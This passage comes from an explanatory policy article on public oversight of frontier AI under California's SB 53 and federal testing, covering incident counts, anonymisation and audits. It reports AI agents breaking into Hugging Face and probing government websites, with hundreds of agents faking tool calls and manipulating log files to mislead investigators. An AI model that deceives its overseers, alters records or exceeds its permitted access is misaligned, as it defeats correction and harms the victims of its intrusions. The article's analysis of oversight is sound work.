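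The public did learn a good deal about the FAA in other ways. The agency published a summary of its review and invited comments on the changes it planned to require. A panel that included experts from nine foreign regulators examined how the FAA had originally certified the aircraft. A House committee gathered about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others, and concluded in September 2020 that "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" had contributed to the crashes.

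Outsiders found out that an overseer had failed, mostly because a committee had powers that a FOIA requester lacks. But the committee's investigation didn't begin until after the second crash. Its findings explained what had gone wrong the first time, but independent engineers couldn't use them to test the evidence for letting the aircraft fly again.

### What a count of incidents can tell readers

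From January 2027, Cal OES's annual report will be the most regular public evidence of how SB 53 is working. Suppose the first one records 20 critical safety incidents (every figure in this example is invented). The number of reports depends on two things that readers can't see:

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

Twenty reports could mean that 20 incidents occurred and developers reported them all, or that 100 occurred and developers reported one in five. If the number of reports rose to 40 the following year, incidents might have doubled, or developers might have reported twice as large a share of them. A newspaper could report the increase accurately and present it as either a safety crisis or a success for the law.

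An auditor could distinguish these possibilities by searching a sample of developers' logs for incidents and checking how many had reached Cal OES. If she found 10 incidents and nine had been reported, developers would be reporting about 90% of incidents, and the 20 reports would represent about 22 incidents. If only two had been reported, the reporting rate would be about 20%, and there would be about 100 incidents in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

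Ten incidents is a small sample, however. With two of the ten reported, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share reported runs from about 2.5% to 56%, so the total number of incidents could be anywhere from about 36 to 800. The method also assumes that the auditor is as likely to find an unreported incident as a reported one. If she and the developers all tend to notice the obvious incidents, she will overestimate the share reported. Her rough estimate would still be more useful than the count of reported incidents alone.

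Anonymity causes a separate difficulty when the law applies to very few companies. SB 53 doesn't specify how to make the figures anonymous. Suppose it applies to five developers, and Cal OES borrows a common rule from statistical agencies, publishing a number only if at least three companies contributed to it:

| Type of incident | Reports | Developers that reported one | What Cal OES publishes |
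|---|---|---|---|
| A model deceived its developer | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Loss of control caused an injury | 4 | 2 | Nothing |
| Theft of weights caused an injury | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

Cal OES might have to withhold the total too. If it published a total of 20, readers could subtract the 15 incidents of the other kinds and learn that developers had reported five of the two hidden kinds. The developer that reported the theft could then subtract its own to work out how many the others had reported.

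The public would see only the total of 15 incidents. They could not tell whether three developers had five each or one of them had 13, which would suggest a serious problem at that lab. Cal OES could hide the companies better by combining several years of data, but it would then publish the figures too late to help anyone choose a safer model.

### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

In the Hugging Face attack, the public learned of a serious incident from the two companies involved and then from outside researchers. OpenAI's agents attacked on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report and Fortune, and it told the public later that month. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August.

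The public therefore heard first from the victim. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model was involved, as ten House members from both parties pointed out in a letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A faster reporting deadline wouldn't have fixed this, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the agents had attacked part of OpenAI's own network instead, no outside victim would have raised the alarm.

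According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, the same lawmakers noted a more worrying finding from the independent review. Hundreds of agents had organised themselves, faked tool calls (requests to run other software) and manipulated log files. A government inspector who relied on those logs could have reached the wrong conclusion in good faith. The auditor in the counting example would have the same problem, so she would need records that the models couldn't alter.

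The public learned of other incidents from the developers too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public may therefore have waited almost four months to hear of the first breach. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

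The government websites should be the easiest case for officials to investigate, because agencies keep their own server logs and can compare them with OpenAI's account. The agencies could also publish the date they first noticed the probing. That would show whether the government detected the agents itself or heard about them from OpenAI, without revealing any weakness in the sites.

The ten House members wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by developers. An advocacy coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, claiming in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do (ARI, 2026). That is an exaggeration, given the detail in METR's report and in the safety frameworks that developers publish. But METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate,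 and no government body has given the public a comparable account of the attack.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September and demanded that Sam Altman provide details of the attack, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. OpenAI told reporters that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley leads a Senate subcommittee, so he has more leverage than the senators who wrote in the summer. But his questions went to the company, and its answers wouldn't necessarily show whether CAISI or another agency had missed a warning.

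The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, but its terms are private, so outsiders can't tell how much his request would have added.

### Did anyone file a report under SB 53?

Anyone trying to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to California would first have to determine whether SB 53 required it to. The agents' manipulation of log files looks like the kind of deception the law covers, if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might argue that the risk fell short of that standard, or that the deception happened during a test. But the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skills.

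If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it, and Cal OES can refuse to release it. A records request might not even establish that the report exists, because the California Supreme Court held in *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001) that the Public Records Act doesn't require an agency to list the records it is withholding.

Cal OES could confirm that it had received a report, or OpenAI could announce that it had filed one. Otherwise, the clearest sign of a missing report would be a lawsuit by the Attorney General. If he doesn't sue, OpenAI may have complied, it may have had no duty to report, or he may have missed a violation. The first annual report is unlikely to show which, because Cal OES has to remove details that would identify the developer.

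### Who else could check?

Employees are often the first to know that something has gone wrong. Scripps News reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Lawmakers noticed his warning, but because it was about the companies' priorities, it gave them no way to check a particular government test.

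SB 53 protects some employees who give more specific warnings. Goodwin explains that an employee can sue a developer for retaliation and need only show that her warning probably contributed to how she was treated. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, she can recover her legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

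These protections don't cover warnings to state legislators or journalists. An engineer who took her concerns to Becker would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which may protect a report of lawbreaking but not necessarily a warning about a danger that broke no law.

Staff at a lab also rarely know what a regulator did with their employer's report. The regulator's staff do, and most of what outsiders know about the pressure on CAISI comes from current and former officials who spoke to reporters. Federal law protects an employee's right to give information to Congress, but classified information has to go through an authorised channel such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. People usually blow the whistle on failures, and their silence isn't good evidence that a programme works.

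An audit could show where the oversight succeeds as well as where it fails. California's State Auditor has broad legal access to agencies' files, including confidential ones, and takes assignments from the Joint Legislative Audit Committee. Becker sits on that committee and could ask it to order an audit of Cal OES. The audit could establish how many internal-use summaries arrived on time, how many were read by an expert, and what Cal OES did about the worrying ones. Cal OES might object that SB 53 restricts the summaries to personnel with a need to know, so it would help if the Legislature explicitly gave the auditor access. The auditor would also have to hire people who understand frontier models.

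The Government Accountability Office could do the same for federal testing. Auditors have reported on earlier programmes without having to release anything that a company had shared in confidence. GAO counted the submissions to the infrastructure programme and found out why owners were holding back, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general documented the fall in the number of companies using the cyber-threat service.

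GAO gives priority to work that a law requires or that committee leaders request, so a single senator may wait a long time. It has also had trouble getting information from the White House. In 2001, it tried to find out who in industry Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had consulted. GAO sued when he refused to say, and a federal judge dismissed the case in *Walker v. Cheney* (2002) because the head of GAO lacked standing. GAO later reported that it couldn't determine how far the energy industry had influenced the policy. The two Democratic senators asked a similar question about the AI framework in October. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017, but a president could still claim privilege over records held in the White House.

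Courts are slower and decide a narrower question. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for the government to respond to its request, and had to sue in the meantime. It received a title, some dates, page counts and a list of exemptions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) notes that the government's letter doesn't reveal what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. A judge can order officials to release the framework, but someone with technical expertise would still have to assess whether the tests it describes are any good.

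### The minimum an outsider needs to know

A person can judge a regulator without reading all of its files. The table lists the main facts they would need and how much of each the two governments make public.

| Fact | What it would help to judge | Federal review | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review or a report | Whether dangerous cases escape the rules | An outline in the executive order | In the statute |
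| How many developers the rules apply to, and how many took part or complied | Whether anyone is staying away | Not public | No duty to publish |
| How many models or reports officials examined, and how quickly | Whether officials can keep up | More than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026 | Anonymised incident data from January 2027 |
| What officials did about the problems they found | Whether the findings change anything | A few examples | No duty to publish |
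| An independent estimate of what officials missed | Whether reports are complete | None published | None required |
| How many technical experts the agency employs | Whether it can understand what it reads | Partial, mostly from the press | No duty to publish |
| Who outside the agency checked its work, and whether they saw everything they asked for | Whether anyone could have caught a mistake | Not public | No outside check required |

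Most of these facts describe the regulator, so officials could publish them without revealing a developer's secrets. An average review time, for example, doesn't identify a company or help anyone copy a model.

Publishing how many developers took part is more sensitive when there are only five. If Cal OES announced that four had sent their summaries, journalists would try to identify the fifth. That seems acceptable under SB 53, because a company that ignores a legal duty has a weak claim to anonymity. In the federal review, publishing the same number could expose a developer that had lawfully declined to volunteer. For that review, the government could publish the number once a year, after the models concerned had been released, to avoid revealing an unreleased model.
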